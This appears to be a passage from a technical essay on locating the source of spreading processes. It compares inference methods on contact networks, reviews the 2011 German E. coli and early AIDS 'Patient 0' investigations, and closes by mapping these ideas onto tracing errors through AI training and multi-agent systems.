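- Above 0.7, entropy was low and the source was easy to detect.

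The pattern was much the same for different recovery probabilities, and it fits the last section's point about steady spreads. If every contact transmitted, an outbreak on a large grid would be a diamond with the source at its centre. When few contacts transmit, the outbreak's shape depends on chance, and most nodes in a small cluster could have started it.

A high transmission probability helps only if the outbreak has room to grow. On a 3 × 3 grid, outbreaks from different sources soon fill the whole network and look almost identical, so entropy is high again. Huber and Kaaser (2026), in *Finding Patient Zero via Low-Dimensional Geometric Embeddings*, found a similar effect when they varied the number of links instead. They simulated independent-cascade outbreaks on random networks and picked the node closest to the "centre of gravity" of the infected nodes, measured by network distance.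 The method ranked the true source best near the density at which most of the network becomes connected. Outbreaks in very sparse networks died out before leaving much of a pattern, while those in dense networks spread too evenly to indicate the source.

Zhan and colleagues note that low entropy means only that the inferred distribution is concentrated, not that it is concentrated on the right node. On the lattice, the same model generated the outbreaks and the posteriors, so concentration was a fair guide to accuracy. In a real outbreak the model may be wrong, and the posterior can then be concentrated on the wrong node.

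### Calculating without matching

Several methods avoid the search for matching outbreaks by asking an easier question about each node separately. If the outbreak began at candidate c, how likely is it that this particular node would now be susceptible, infected or recovered? They then multiply the probabilities of the observed states together and use the product as the likelihood of the snapshot. Three of the methods that Brack and colleagues compared work this way:

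- The individual-based approximation updates each node's probabilities step by step, as if its neighbours' states were independent. It overestimates infection, because probability that flows from one node to its neighbour can flow back again, as though the two had reinfected each other.
- Dynamic message passing prevents this echo. When it works out whether a node has caught the infection, it leaves out anything that the node itself could have passed on. The node probabilities are then exact on a tree.
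- Monte Carlo mean-field simulates outbreaks from each candidate and counts how often each node ends up in each state. With enough runs, these probabilities are right on any network.

But the product can be wrong even when the probability for each node is exact, because people who meet often tend to be infected together. Suppose five housemates always catch a disease together or not at all. They would catch it with probability 0.6 if the outbreak began at X and 0.3 if it began at Y. If all five are ill, X is twice as likely as Y to be the origin, so the posterior for X is 67%. Multiplying the five probabilities counts the same evidence five times, which raises the ratio to 2^5, or 32, and the posterior for X to 97%.

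Belief propagation keeps track of these dependencies. Its unknowns are when each node was infected, how long it took to recover, and when it would have passed the infection to each neighbour. The rules of the spreading model limit how these can combine. Every node except the source must be infected at the earliest time a neighbour transmitted to it, and transmission can happen only at a recorded contact while the sender is infected. The snapshot adds constraints, since a node that is healthy today cannot have an infection time in the past.

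The algorithm then passes messages along the edges. Each message summarises which infection times are plausible for one node, given everything on its side of the edge. Nodes combine the messages they receive and send new ones until the messages stop changing. The probability that a node was infected at the start is its posterior probability of being the source. The result is exact on a tree but approximate on a network with cycles, where a message can travel round a loop and be counted again as new evidence.

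A graph neural network learns from examples to find the source of an outbreak. The researcher simulates many outbreaks from every node and labels each with its true source. The network receives a snapshot of an outbreak in which each node carries a few numbers that encode its state. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours using adjustable weights, so after five layers a node's numbers reflect everything within five steps of it. A final layer converts each node's numbers into a score and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to give the true sources more probability. Brack and colleagues tested a version called the Backtracking Network, which also takes in the times at which each pair of people met.

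### Seven methods on eight networks

For years it was hard to tell which of these methods worked best, because researchers tested them on different networks and often compared them with weak alternatives. In November 2026, Brack and colleagues tested seven of them on the same simulated SIR outbreaks. The eight networks they used were built from dated contacts among a troop of baboons, villagers in Malawi, office workers in France, students in Boston and Copenhagen, people who checked in at the same places in New York and Tokyo, and sex workers and their clients in Brazil. The Brazilian network, known as Escort, was the largest, with 2,133 people.

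For each network, they set the transmission probability so that R0 was about 1.5, 2 or 2.5. They generated roughly 8,000 to 12,000 test outbreaks, with every node as the source equally often. The methods that learn from simulations had 100 outbreaks per node. Methods that needed the outbreak's duration or the infection and recovery rates were given the true values. The main measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of outbreaks in which the true source was among the five highest-ranked candidates.

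One of the two baselines ranked the candidates at random, after excluding anyone who could not have reached all the affected people through contacts in the right order. The other was the Jordan centre, adapted to dated contacts. Either belief propagation or the Backtracking Network came first on every network and at every R0, except for one case in Copenhagen, where a simpler graph neural network did. Their advantage over choosing a random candidate varied greatly, as these results for an R0 of 2.5 show.

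| Network | People | Pairs ever in contact | Random candidate | Belief propagation | Backtracking Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escort | 2,133 | 0.2% | 69.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| Village in Malawi | 82 | 9.3% | 29.1% | 42.6% | 49.7% |
| Office in France | 91 | 16.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| Copenhagen students | 676 | 22.9% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 47.6% |

In the Escort network, people had about five partners each over the year of the simulated epidemic, and most pairs met only once. Few routes could therefore have carried the infection to everyone who had it. In Copenhagen, phones recorded the average student near about 155 others over twelve days, often several times each. Almost any early case could have led to the same result, and the best method beat a random candidate by only 5.5 percentage points. The Jordan centre did no better than a random candidate in Copenhagen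 and slightly worse in the Escort network.

A random candidate does so well partly because the dates of the contacts often rule out most of the infected people as the source. On Escort, an outbreak at this R0 reached 13% of the network on average, or almost 300 people, but often only a handful of them could have infected all the rest in the time available. The baseline excludes the others without any model of how the disease spreads.

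The other reason is that many simulated outbreaks are tiny. At an R0 of 1.5, between 20% and 47% of outbreaks, depending on the network, never left the source, and between 57% and 74% reached at most five people. When an outbreak affects five people or fewer, any method will have the true source in its top five. At an R0 of 2.5, about 36% of the Copenhagen outbreaks consisted of the source alone. Without these, picking candidates at random puts the source in the top five about 10% of the time, and the Backtracking Network, the best method in Copenhagen, does so about 18% of the time. On Escort, the corresponding figures are 62% for random picks and 99% for the Backtracking Network.

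Small outbreaks have the opposite effect on entropy. If two people are infected and each is equally likely to have started the outbreak, top-5 accuracy is 100% but normalised entropy is 1, its worst possible value. A report that a method "finds the source" 90% of the time therefore means little without the outbreak sizes and the score from picking candidates at random.

### Confidence that the evidence does not support

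The three methods that multiply single-node probabilities did worse than the two leading methods. They were also badly overconfident, often putting most of the probability on one or two nodes. Brack and colleagues also scored the methods with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and in some cases the three scored worse than if they had given every candidate the same probability.

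In a network of 327 high-school students, Sterchi and colleagues found that two methods ranked the true source among their top five about equally often, 46% of the time for Monte Carlo mean-field and 48% for their best graph neural network. Those accuracy figures hide a large difference in confidence. Mean-field put 90% of its probability on fewer than two students on average, while the graph neural network spread it over about 96. The graph neural network is much safer for deciding whom to accuse, because it at least shows how uncertain the source remains given the snapshot.

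Sterchi and colleagues concluded that graph neural networks substantially outperform older methods, based on results from six networks with fixed contacts. On a well-known network of 34 members of a karate club, their best graph neural network had a top-5 accuracy of 73%, against 66% for Monte Carlo mean-field and 61% for the soft-margin estimator. But they did not test belief propagation, an older method that needs no training. When Brack, Sterchi and their colleagues tested it in the later study, it did best on four of the eight networks. They suspect that neural networks have a good reputation in this field partly because of the methods they were compared with.

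Computing time may decide between the two leading methods. For one setting in Copenhagen, belief propagation took about 25 seconds per outbreak, or 69 hours for the roughly 10,000 test outbreaks. The Backtracking Network took roughly ten hours to train, then processed all of them in a few minutes. An investigator with one outbreak would choose belief propagation, but one who monitors the same network all the time might prefer to train the Backtracking Network.

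### When only some people are tested

In another experiment, Brack and colleagues hid the states of a growing share of the nodes, until only 10% were visible. This adds possible sources, because any hidden node might have started the outbreak. The two leading methods still performed fairly well, although belief propagation declined quickly on the Malawi network. The soft-margin estimator, which was mediocre with complete snapshots, became competitive with them. With only a few visible nodes, a simulated outbreak has a reasonable chance of matching all of them exactly, so the estimator comes close to direct Monte Carlo.

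On three of the four networks in this experiment, the accuracy of the methods that multiply single-node probabilities dropped sharply as soon as some states were missing, then recovered a little when very few states were still visible. This odd pattern is further reason to distrust the product of those probabilities. All four networks were small, with at most 91 nodes. The visible nodes were a random sample that always included at least one affected person, whereas the people who come forward for testing in a real outbreak are rarely a random sample.

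### A wrong model can reverse the verdict

So far the investigator has known how the infection spreads. Suppose, as in the first section's two-person example, that A is three times as likely to infect B as B is to infect A, say 0.9 against 0.3, and that both are now infected. The posterior probability that A was the source is again 0.75. An investigator who swaps the two numbers gets 0.25 for A, and so names B with a probability of 0.75. The investigator can't detect the error from the snapshot, because both models allow for two infected people.

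Zhan and colleagues stress that running more simulations improves the numerical approximation but does not correct errors in the assumed transmission or recovery rates. With the numbers swapped, a hundred runs might give 0.2 or 0.3, and a hundred million would give 0.25 to several decimal places.

An investigator who knows the two numbers but not which is which can average over both possibilities. Each candidate then has a likelihood of (0.9 + 0.3)/2, and the posterior is 50%, which reflects the investigator's ignorance. A common alternative is to give each candidate the parameter values that suit it best, but this can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose an outbreak began on one of five equally plausible days. If A started it, the snapshot has a probability of 0.5 for one of those days and zero for the other four. If B started it, the probability is 0.2 for every day. Choosing the best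 day for each candidate favours A, by 0.5 to 0.2, while averaging over the days favours B, by 0.2 to 0.1. Averaging seems better here, because A fits well only if the outbreak began on one particular day, and there is no independent reason to believe that it did.

Unknown parameters can also make it impossible to identify a source that would otherwise be easy to find. The first section described a line of three nodes with a sensor in the middle, where the infection takes one unit of time to arrive from either end. If it took one unit from the left and two from the right, the arrival time would reveal the source. But if the investigator doesn't know which side is slower, an infection that arrives after one unit could have come from the left along a fast left edge or from the right along a fast right edge. Repeating the outbreak would only give the same arrival time, so the investigator needs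 to measure the edges.

### How wrong were the models in the tests?

Brack and colleagues gave the methods a wrong infection rate, recovery rate or start time, one at a time, without changing the simulated outbreaks. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and belief propagation and the Backtracking Network often did better with a wrong parameter than the other methods did with the right one. Performance dropped most clearly when the start time was wrong on the Malawi and office networks.

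This is encouraging, but the errors were small. The wrong infection and recovery rates corresponded to an R0 of about 1.9 or 2.1 instead of 2.0, and the start time was off by at most 8 to 10% of the epidemic's duration. Early in a real outbreak, investigators are unlikely to know R0 that precisely. The experiment also used only four small networks. One case hints at the effect of a more basic error. On the baboon network, the lowest recovery rate tested was zero, which turned the SIR model into an SI model, in which no baboon can recover. With that rate, belief propagation, the individual-based approximation and dynamic message passing became less accurate.

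Sterchi and colleagues had tried larger errors. In one experiment, they trained their methods on outbreaks whose durations ranged from zero to four times the true value. In another, they drew the infection rate at random around the true one, and in the most extreme version 95% of the values lay between about a quarter and four times the true rate. Accuracy usually fell, mostly by modest amounts, and their graph neural network stayed ahead of the simulation-based methods. These tests are closer to real uncertainty, but the true value always lay within the range that the methods had trained on, and for the infection rate it was the median. The tests therefore show that a vague model can still be useful, but not that a precise but mistaken one is harmless.

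The records of who met whom, and when, may be wrong too. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues simulated a sexually transmitted infection on the Escort data and shuffled the dates of contacts within time windows of various lengths. Short windows reduced accuracy only a little, and longer ones reduced it more. When they knew the start of the outbreak only to within 50 days either way, they averaged over the possible start dates, and their best guess was the source or one of its direct contacts in about 60% of 500 simulated outbreaks. This is a looser measure than naming the source exactly, but such a guess would still help a health worker decide whom to interview first.

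None of these experiments changed the basic rules of the spread. In a real outbreak, people may stay at home when they hear about it, which removes contacts that are in the model. An infection may also enter a network twice, and a method built for a single source will then search for one person who could have started both clusters.

### Methods that assume less

If the spreading model is so uncertain, one might prefer the Steiner-tree method, which hardly relies on one. It needs no infection or recovery rate and assumes only that short chains of infection are more likely than long ones. For each candidate, it looks for the smallest set of contacts that could have carried the infection, in the right order, from that person to everyone affected. It ranks highest the candidate who needs the fewest contacts. Finding the smallest set exactly is too slow, so Brack and colleagues used the union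 of the shortest paths from the candidate to each affected person.

On Escort at an R0 of 2.5, this gave a top-5 accuracy of 91.8%, against 69.4% for a random candidate. On Copenhagen it scored 42.2%, against 42.1% for a random candidate. The pattern of contacts can reveal a lot about where a spread began when the contact dates leave only a few possible routes, but counting contacts adds almost nothing when short chains connect almost everyone.

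*Latent Distribution Modeling for Source Localization under Training-Inference Observation Mismatch* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes label propagation, another method of this kind, as needing no prior knowledge of the spreading model. Infected nodes start with a positive label and uninfected ones with a negative label. Each node repeatedly mixes its label with those of its neighbours until the values settle, and the method picks as sources the nodes whose labels are higher than those around them. This finds places surrounded by infection, so the method relies on the unstated assumption that sources lie in such places. The last section described a case where this assumption fails, in which a rumour starts in a sparse part of a network and later takes off in a dense part.

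Neural networks have sometimes had the same reputation. Shah and colleagues described theirs as "model agnostic" because it analyzes a snapshot without being given the infection rate or the age of the outbreak. Sterchi and colleagues reject the label, which several other papers have also used, because the network is trained on simulated outbreaks and its weights reflect the rules and rates someone chose for the simulator. They seem right, since a user who never enters an infection rate is still relying on one, and may find it harder to notice when it is wrong.

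A newer approach learns the spreading process from data. *PDSL* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trains one part of its system to propose likely sources and another to predict how a spread from those sources would unfold, then uses the mismatch between the predicted and observed spread to improve the proposal. Nobody has to choose between SI, SIR and independent cascades in advance. However, the system needs examples of past spreads to learn from, and it will go wrong if the new one behaves differently. Learning from past spreads is an improvement over assuming an equation if the dataset is large and relevant.

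The training data can also record more than is known about the real case. Hou and colleagues consider systems that learn from complete histories, which give the state of every node at each step, but must later work from a single snapshot. Their correction for this mismatch gives an average relative improvement of 3.1% over competing methods on a standard measure of accuracy. They also warn that methods that try to run the spread backwards can turn a small error in the snapshot into a large error about the source, because many different histories could have led to nearly the same snapshot.

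### Not identifiable, or hard to compute?

A method may fail to find a source because there is too little evidence to distinguish the candidates or because the calculation is too hard, and these problems need different remedies. In the line of three nodes with equal delays, the arrival time at the middle node is not enough to identify the source, and more computing power would not help. A different measurement is needed, such as one from a sensor at one end. On the Escort network, the contacts contain plenty of information about the source, but exact matching is infeasible because there are 3^2,133 possible snapshots. Belief propagation extracts most of that information in a reasonable time.

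Many failures lie between these extremes. A source may be identifiable in principle, but the only available snapshot fits several candidates about equally well, as with the two infected people in the first section. Better algorithms can then describe the ambiguity correctly but cannot remove it.

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone which kind of failure has occurred. One clue is whether a method improves with more computation. When Brack and colleagues raised the number of training outbreaks per node from 5 to 10,000 on four small networks, the Backtracking Network improved the most, so some of its earlier errors came from too little training. Monte Carlo mean-field soon stopped improving, because more simulations cannot correct the error caused by assuming that nodes are independent. A firmer test is to compare a method with the exact posterior, as Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues could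 do on their lattice. The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for the Copenhagen students, so it is unclear whether 47.6%, the best result of seven methods, is the highest that the snapshots allow.

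## Real outbreaks: contaminated food and the AIDS "Patient 0"

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the source, the network and the rules of the spread. Investigators of a real outbreak have to reconstruct all three, and they can rarely check their answer. The 2011 *E. coli* epidemic in Germany is an exception, because investigators eventually found the farm that had spread it. Two research teams have since used the epidemic to test source-detection methods.

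### The German outbreak

The bacterium was a rare strain, O104:H4, which causes gastroenteritis and sometimes a complication that can lead to kidney failure. Case numbers grew quickly from 8 May and peaked on 21 and 22 May. *Locating the source of large-scale diffusion of foodborne contamination* (Horn and Friedrich, 2018) reports 4,321 cases and 54 deaths, while *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks* (Manitz, Kneib and colleagues, 2014) reports 3,842 cases and 53 deaths.

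Interviews with early patients pointed to raw vegetables, mostly eaten in restaurants, but cucumbers, the first specific suspect, were not the source. According to Food Safety News' *Profile of Germany's Catastrophic Sproutbreak*, laboratory tests found harmful *E. coli* on four cucumbers, three from Spain, and it took days to establish that the Spanish ones did not carry the outbreak strain. Hamburg's health officials had wrongly implicated a Spanish cooperative, which lost more than a month's production and reached a $2.54 million settlement with the city in 2015.

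The actual source was sprouts. Few patients mentioned eating them, since restaurants often served them in salads with cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce. To identify them, investigators had to compare patients with healthy people, study restaurant recipes, and trace deliveries backwards and forwards. On 10 June they confirmed that the outbreak began at a small organic farm in Bienenbüttel, in the northern district of Uelzen. The authorities closed the farm and told the public to avoid raw sprouts, but by then most of the victims had fallen ill.

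The farm was the source within Germany, but the contamination could be traced further back. In June a cluster of people in France fell ill after eating sprouts, and their bacteria were indistinguishable from the German ones. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Shiga toxin-producing E. coli (STEC) O104:H4 2011 outbreaks in Europe*, comparing the seeds behind the two outbreaks pointed to one lot of fenugreek seed from Egypt, though other lots from the same exporter remained possible. As with the two rumours in the earlier example, only a few candidates could have started both outbreaks.

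Even so, the evidence against the seed is indirect. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) blames the seed in *EHEC Outbreak 2011* but concedes that there was no microbiological evidence. The investigators also could not determine where or how the bacterium got onto the seed, according to Bionity's *EHEC outbreak 2011*. "The source" could be the farm, the seed lot or something in Egypt, depending on how far upstream the network extends. In both tests described below, the farm's district counts as the right answer.

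### Distance measured by traffic

Contaminated food follows trade routes, so a distant city may receive it before a nearby village does. Manitz and colleagues therefore replaced distance on the map with effective distance, a measure that Brockmann and Helbing had developed for diseases that spread through air travel. If a fraction p of the goods leaving one district goes to another, the effective length of that link is

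1 − ln p.

The length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its links, and the effective distance between two districts is the length of the shortest route. For example, a direct link that takes 5% of the goods has a length of 4.0. A route of two links that each take half has a length of 3.4, so the indirect route counts as shorter.

An outbreak that looks patchy on a map should look like an evenly expanding ring when distance is measured as effective distance from its true source, but not from elsewhere. For each candidate district, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the effective distances to all districts with at least one case. It then picks the candidate with the smallest √(μ² + σ²).

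Since μ² + σ² equals the average squared distance, the method finds a kind of centre, similar to the Jordan centre but on a network whose links have different lengths. It does not use the number of cases in each district, so a district with one case counts as much as one with a hundred.

Precise records of food shipments did not exist, so Manitz and colleagues had to assume a network. They used a gravity model, in which traffic between two of Germany's 412 districts rises with their populations and falls with distance:

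traffic ∝ √(population 1 × population 2) / (1 + distance / 10 km)^2.6

They then deleted every link that carried less than an even share of a district's traffic, which left 18% of the possible links. The model contained nothing about farms, vegetables or wholesalers.

With this rough network and the case reports for the third week of the outbreak, which ended on the day of the peak, the method ranked Uelzen first. A week later, Uelzen dropped out of the top ten. In the fifth week, the method ranked neighbouring Lüneburg first and Uelzen third. This would still have helped, because the centres of both districts are about 20 km from the farm. Another version, based on the week of each district's first reported case, ranked Uelzen only 30th. Manitz and colleagues suspect that weekly data were too coarse for this version.

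### Counting every route

Horn and Friedrich argue that methods built for epidemics are poorly suited to tracing contaminated food. A contaminated cucumber does not normally infect other cucumbers, so the SI and SIR models describe the wrong process. A district without reported cases may still have received contaminated food, because many illnesses go unreported. Food can usually reach a shop by several routes that are about equally likely, but effective distance uses only the most likely one.

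Their alternative treats each contaminated item as a random walker. At each stop, the item moves on to the next with a probability equal to that stop's share of the outgoing volume, until it reaches a shop or restaurant and leaves the network. If a(s, o) is the probability that an item from source s ends up at outlet o, by any route, the likelihood of s is the product of these probabilities over all reported cases:

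P(cases | s) = a(s, o₁) × a(s, o₂) × … × a(s, o_K)

Listing every route would take far too long on a large network, but one matrix calculation gives all the values of a at once:

A = (I − Q)⁻¹R

Q contains the probabilities of moving from one supplier to another, and R contains the probabilities of moving from a supplier to an outlet. The inverse (I − Q)⁻¹ equals I + Q + Q² + …. Its terms cover routes with zero moves between suppliers, then one, then two, and so on, before the final move to an outlet.

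Horn and Friedrich illustrate the benefit with five nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 are producers, node 3 is a wholesaler, and nodes 4 and 5 are shops. Node 1 sends half its food straight to shop 4 and half to the wholesaler. Node 2 sends everything to the wholesaler, which passes 30% to shop 4 and 70% to shop 5. One customer of each shop has fallen ill.

- From node 1, an item reaches shop 4 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and shop 5 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The likelihood is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.
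- From node 2 or node 3, the likelihood is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- If one counts only the likeliest route to each shop, node 1 gets 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 and falls behind the other two.

If we count all routes and start with a uniform prior, node 1 is the most likely source, with a posterior probability of 35% against 32% for each of the others. More cases could distinguish node 1 from the others. For example, if 20 people fell ill, 13 of them customers of shop 4, node 1 would be about 180 times as likely as node 2. But no number of cases could distinguish node 2 from node 3, because everything from node 2 passes through node 3, so contamination starting at either would lead to the same expected pattern of illness. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to test food at node 2.

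Real sales data contain similar ties. Kaufman, Lessler and colleagues (2014), in *A Likelihood-Based Approach to Identifying Contaminated Food Products Using Sales Data*, tried to identify the contaminated product instead of the place. They used a German retailer's sales of 580 dairy products in 3,513 postal zones and simulated an outbreak from each product. With 50 cases, the product ranked most likely was the contaminated one more than 80% of the time. Most of the difficulty came from products with similar sales patterns. If several products had identical patterns, more cases would not help distinguish them.

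### How good was the test?

For the real outbreak, Horn and Friedrich built a network from a model of vegetable transport between 402 German districts and into them from 50 importing sources abroad. The model drew on statistics of farm production, consumption and freight. They assumed that vegetables go from the producer to a specialised wholesaler, then to a distribution wholesaler, then to a restaurant. The table compares their results with those of Manitz and colleagues up to the week investigators confirmed the farm. The distances are averages for each method's three highest-ranked districts.

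| Week | Random walk: rank of Uelzen | Random walk: distance from farm | Effective distance: rank of Uelzen | Effective distance: distance from farm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 180 km | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 149 km | – | – |
| 3 | 2 | 84 km | 1 | 71 km |
| 4 | 2 | 41 km | over 10 | 98 km |
| 5 | 1 | 29 km | 3 | 44 km |
| 6 | 1 | 29 km | 1 | 30 km |

The random walk gave steadier results. In weeks 2 to 4, it ranked Lüchow-Dannenberg first, a district that borders Uelzen. It would have identified the right area almost four weeks before the investigators did.

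However, both teams ran their tests years later, when they already knew the answer. They also knew there was an outbreak to explain. Week 2 ended on 14 May, but the health authorities did not notice a cluster of infections until 19 May. The case counts came from an official database that Horn and Friedrich consulted in 2016, when it could include late reports and corrections that a team working in May 2011 would not have had.

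Knowing the answer can also influence how researchers build a network, even if they act in good faith. They have to choose the number of wholesalers, how traffic falls with distance and how to adjust for population density. Manitz and colleagues varied the exponents in their gravity model and found the results quite robust. But when Horn and Friedrich ran effective distance on their own network, it was much less accurate than in the published results, so they used the published results for comparison. The table therefore compares combinations of method and network rather than the methods alone. Their simulations give better evidence for counting all routes, because both methods used the same networks. When a few routes dominated, the random walk was more accurate by around 10%, and when all routes were equally likely, effective distance did no better than a random guess.

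Neither team reports how well a cruder rule, such as picking the middle of the worst-affected region, would have done. The farm was in northern Germany, where most of the cases were, so such a rule might have come fairly close. The tests make it plausible that these methods could have directed inspectors to the right part of the country, though they would not have identified the farm.

The networks also left out the last step, from shop to home. Official records list cases by where patients live, but people often shop elsewhere. Schlaich, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *A Gravity-Based Food Flow Model to Identify the Source of Foodborne Disease*, modelled grocery shopping in one German county and estimated that people buy about 70% of their groceries outside their home postcode. In simulated outbreaks there, including these shopping trips made it significantly easier to identify the supermarket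 chain responsible. The problem is probably smaller for whole districts than for postcodes.

Further tests would help, but few outbreaks have a confirmed source. US authorities recorded 13,352 outbreaks of foodborne disease from 1998 to 2008. According to the figures Horn and Friedrich cite, investigators traced 4,887 of them, or 37%, to a single food and pathogen, and fewer than 15% of those, or less than 6% of all the outbreaks, to a specific point of contamination. The solved cases are unlikely to be typical, since investigators presumably work hardest on large outbreaks and succeed more often when the evidence is clear. In Germany, the authorities took six years to identify a meat producer as the source of a *Listeria* outbreak that made 37 people ill across 12 states.

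### How one man became "Patient 0"

The food investigators knew which bacterium they were looking for and roughly how long it takes to make people ill. In 1982, nobody knew what caused AIDS or how long it took to make people ill. Curran and Jaffe recall in *AIDS*, a history of the early response by the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), that many scientists doubted that an infection caused it at all. That year, a member of the local gay community told David Auerbach, a CDC officer in Los Angeles, about a possible sexual link between some patients.

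Auerbach, Darrow and colleagues (1984), in *Cluster of cases of the acquired immune deficiency syndrome*, collected the names of sexual partners for 13 of the first 19 gay men with AIDS in southern California. Nine of the 13 had had sex with another AIDS patient within five years of falling ill. Four had had sex with the same man from outside California, who was also a partner of four patients in New York. The study eventually linked 40 patients in ten cities. This was good evidence for the hypothesis it tested, that AIDS was infectious and spread through sex.

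The man from outside California became known as the origin of the epidemic partly because of a misreading. Worobey, Watts and colleagues (2016), in *1970s and ‘Patient 0’ HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history*, explain that investigators called him Patient "O", for "Out-of-California", and numbered the other patients in the cluster. Someone misread the letter as a zero. The published diagram showed "Patient 0" near the centre of the network.

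Auerbach and colleagues repeatedly said that Patient 0 was probably not the source. But in 1987 Randy Shilts's popular history *And the Band Played On* named him as Gaétan Dugas, a French-Canadian flight attendant, and press coverage of the book strongly suggested that he had started the North American epidemic. *Patient Zero*, a historical study of the episode, describes how Shilts's portrait of Dugas soon became part of debates about criminalizing reckless HIV transmission.

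The contact map never supported this story. Dugas gave investigators the names of nearly 10% of his partners over several years, while many other patients could name only a handful. Each name could add a link to the map, so he looked more central than he would have if everyone had answered as fully. At least four other men in the cluster had symptoms before his began in December 1979, one of them in February 1978.

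The map also relied on an incubation period that was far too short. From six pairs of patients, Auerbach and colleagues estimated that symptoms appeared an average of 10.5 months after sexual contact. Later research put the average at close to ten years, so most of the men had caught the virus long before the encounters on the map. Andrew Moss, an epidemiologist, made this argument in a 1988 letter to The New York Review of Books, and concluded that the investigators had constructed the cluster to fit what they then believed about incubation. The misspecified forward model affected the data as well as the inference, because the investigators' beliefs about timing influenced which contacts they looked for.

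Moss also pointed out that many people could have brought the virus to San Francisco. He and his colleagues had interviewed about half of the city's first 500 AIDS patients. A third of those interviewed had had sex in New York in the late 1970s, so removing one traveller would probably have changed little.

### What the genomes added

The virus's genome contains some of the information about the order of infections that a contact map lacks. The virus occasionally makes errors when it copies its genome, and later copies inherit them.

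Suppose three patients have all had sex with one another, so they have equivalent positions on the contact map. The viruses of two of them share a mutation that is absent from the third patient's virus and from a distantly related strain. Because the distant strain lacks the mutation, the version without it is probably older. The third patient's viral lineage therefore probably split off first, before the mutation arose, and the other two separated later. The search for marks of descent in AI models uses the same idea.

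This gives the order of the branches in the viral family tree, which may not match the order in which people were infected, because the virus keeps mutating inside each person and, as in the HIV court cases, an untested third person may be involved. If mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate, counting them also gives approximate dates. Worobey and colleagues estimated about 0.0025 changes per position per year, or roughly 20 a year over the about 8,500 positions they sequenced.

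They needed samples from before anyone had recognised AIDS, and found them in blood collected for hepatitis B studies in New York and San Francisco in 1978 and 1979. The viral RNA had broken into short pieces, so they copied many overlapping fragments and put the sequence back together. They recovered eight nearly complete genomes from 53 samples with HIV antibodies. They also sequenced the virus from blood that Dugas had given in 1983.

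The US viruses formed one branch within an older and more diverse Caribbean epidemic. The virus reached the United States in about 1971 (range 1969 to 1973), and the common ancestor of the US viruses circulated in New York (posterior probability 0.99). The early San Francisco viruses were all closely related, which suggests that most infections there came from a single introduction from New York in about 1976.

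Dugas's virus was a typical US strain of its time and did not sit near the base of the US branch, so it gives no evidence that he was the first case. Several other East Coast patients had viruses much closer than his to the early Californian ones, which would not be expected if he had brought the virus to California. Worobey and colleagues conclude that he linked patients in New York and Los Angeles through sexual contact, but that their results refute the belief that he infected those patients with HIV. They could estimate where and when the US epidemic began but could not identify the person who started it.

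Even this depended on early samples, which came from blood that the hepatitis researchers had happened to keep. When Worobey and colleagues repeated the analysis with US viruses collected between 1997 and 2007, the probability that the US ancestor had lived in New York fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which would have made New York only a reasonable guess.

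## What would be the network, the snapshot and the source in an AI failure

Investigators of the German *E. coli* outbreak had to guess how food moved around the country, but they knew that the nodes were places and that contaminated food travelled between them. Anyone looking for the source of an AI failure must first decide what the nodes are and what passes between them.

The table below maps the network, the snapshot and the source onto four settings: training examples that shape one model's weights, models trained on other models' outputs, agents that send one another messages, and the components of a serving system (the software that delivers a model to its users). The mapping is an interpretation, not an established result, although the column on agents follows published models.

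| | Training examples | Models trained on models | Agents | Serving system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | Examples, plus one shared set of weights | Models | Calls to an agent | Model version, system prompt, filters, tools, connecting code |
| Edges | From each example to the weights, none between examples | From a model to any model trained on its outputs | From a call to any later call that receives its output | From a component to any component that uses its output |
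| Forward model | The training procedure | How often a trait survives a round of training | How often an agent adopts, alters or corrects an error | How a fault in one component affects the others |
| Snapshot | The finished weights, or only the behaviour | Which models have the trait | Which outputs rely on the error | Which components or requests fail |
| Must a single first node exist? | No, many examples can act jointly | No, a trait can arise separately in several models | No, a failed task can have several independent faults | No, changes can do harm only in combination |
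| Normally recorded | Data and settings, by the developer | Sometimes the parent model, less often the origin of the training text | Messages and tool calls in order, for a limited time | Selected events, split between companies |

### Agents come closest

Messages between agents look most like an epidemic. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a group of agents. An edge runs from agent j to agent i if j's output becomes part of i's input. Their forward model gives the probability s that agent i relies on the claim in the next round:

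s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × (1 − product of (1 − β × s_j(t)) over all senders j)

Here β is the chance that a sender that relies on the claim gets the receiver to rely on it too, and δ is the chance that an agent stops relying on it. If β is 0.5 and an agent reads messages from two agents that both rely on the claim, the chance that neither gets it to adopt the claim is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.75.

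Xie and colleagues fitted this model to planted errors in four kinds of network, and it closely matched the average growth of the errors. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim and the process was close to SI. The fit is encouraging, but it does not test source detection. The equation treats the senders as independent, as does the individual-based approximation that did poorly in the comparison of seven methods. The model may predict how many agents an error will reach but be of little use for finding which agent made it.

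Even taking the snapshot requires judgement. Xie and colleagues count an agent as affected if its conclusion depends on the claim, whether or not it repeats the wording. They do not count an agent that mentions the claim to reject it.

Unlike a snapshot, an agent log usually records the order of messages. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats every call to an agent as a separate node, so an exchange between two agents forms a sequence rather than a cycle. If the record is complete, an investigator can find where a particular false claim first appears by reading from the start. It is harder to decide which of several early errors mattered.

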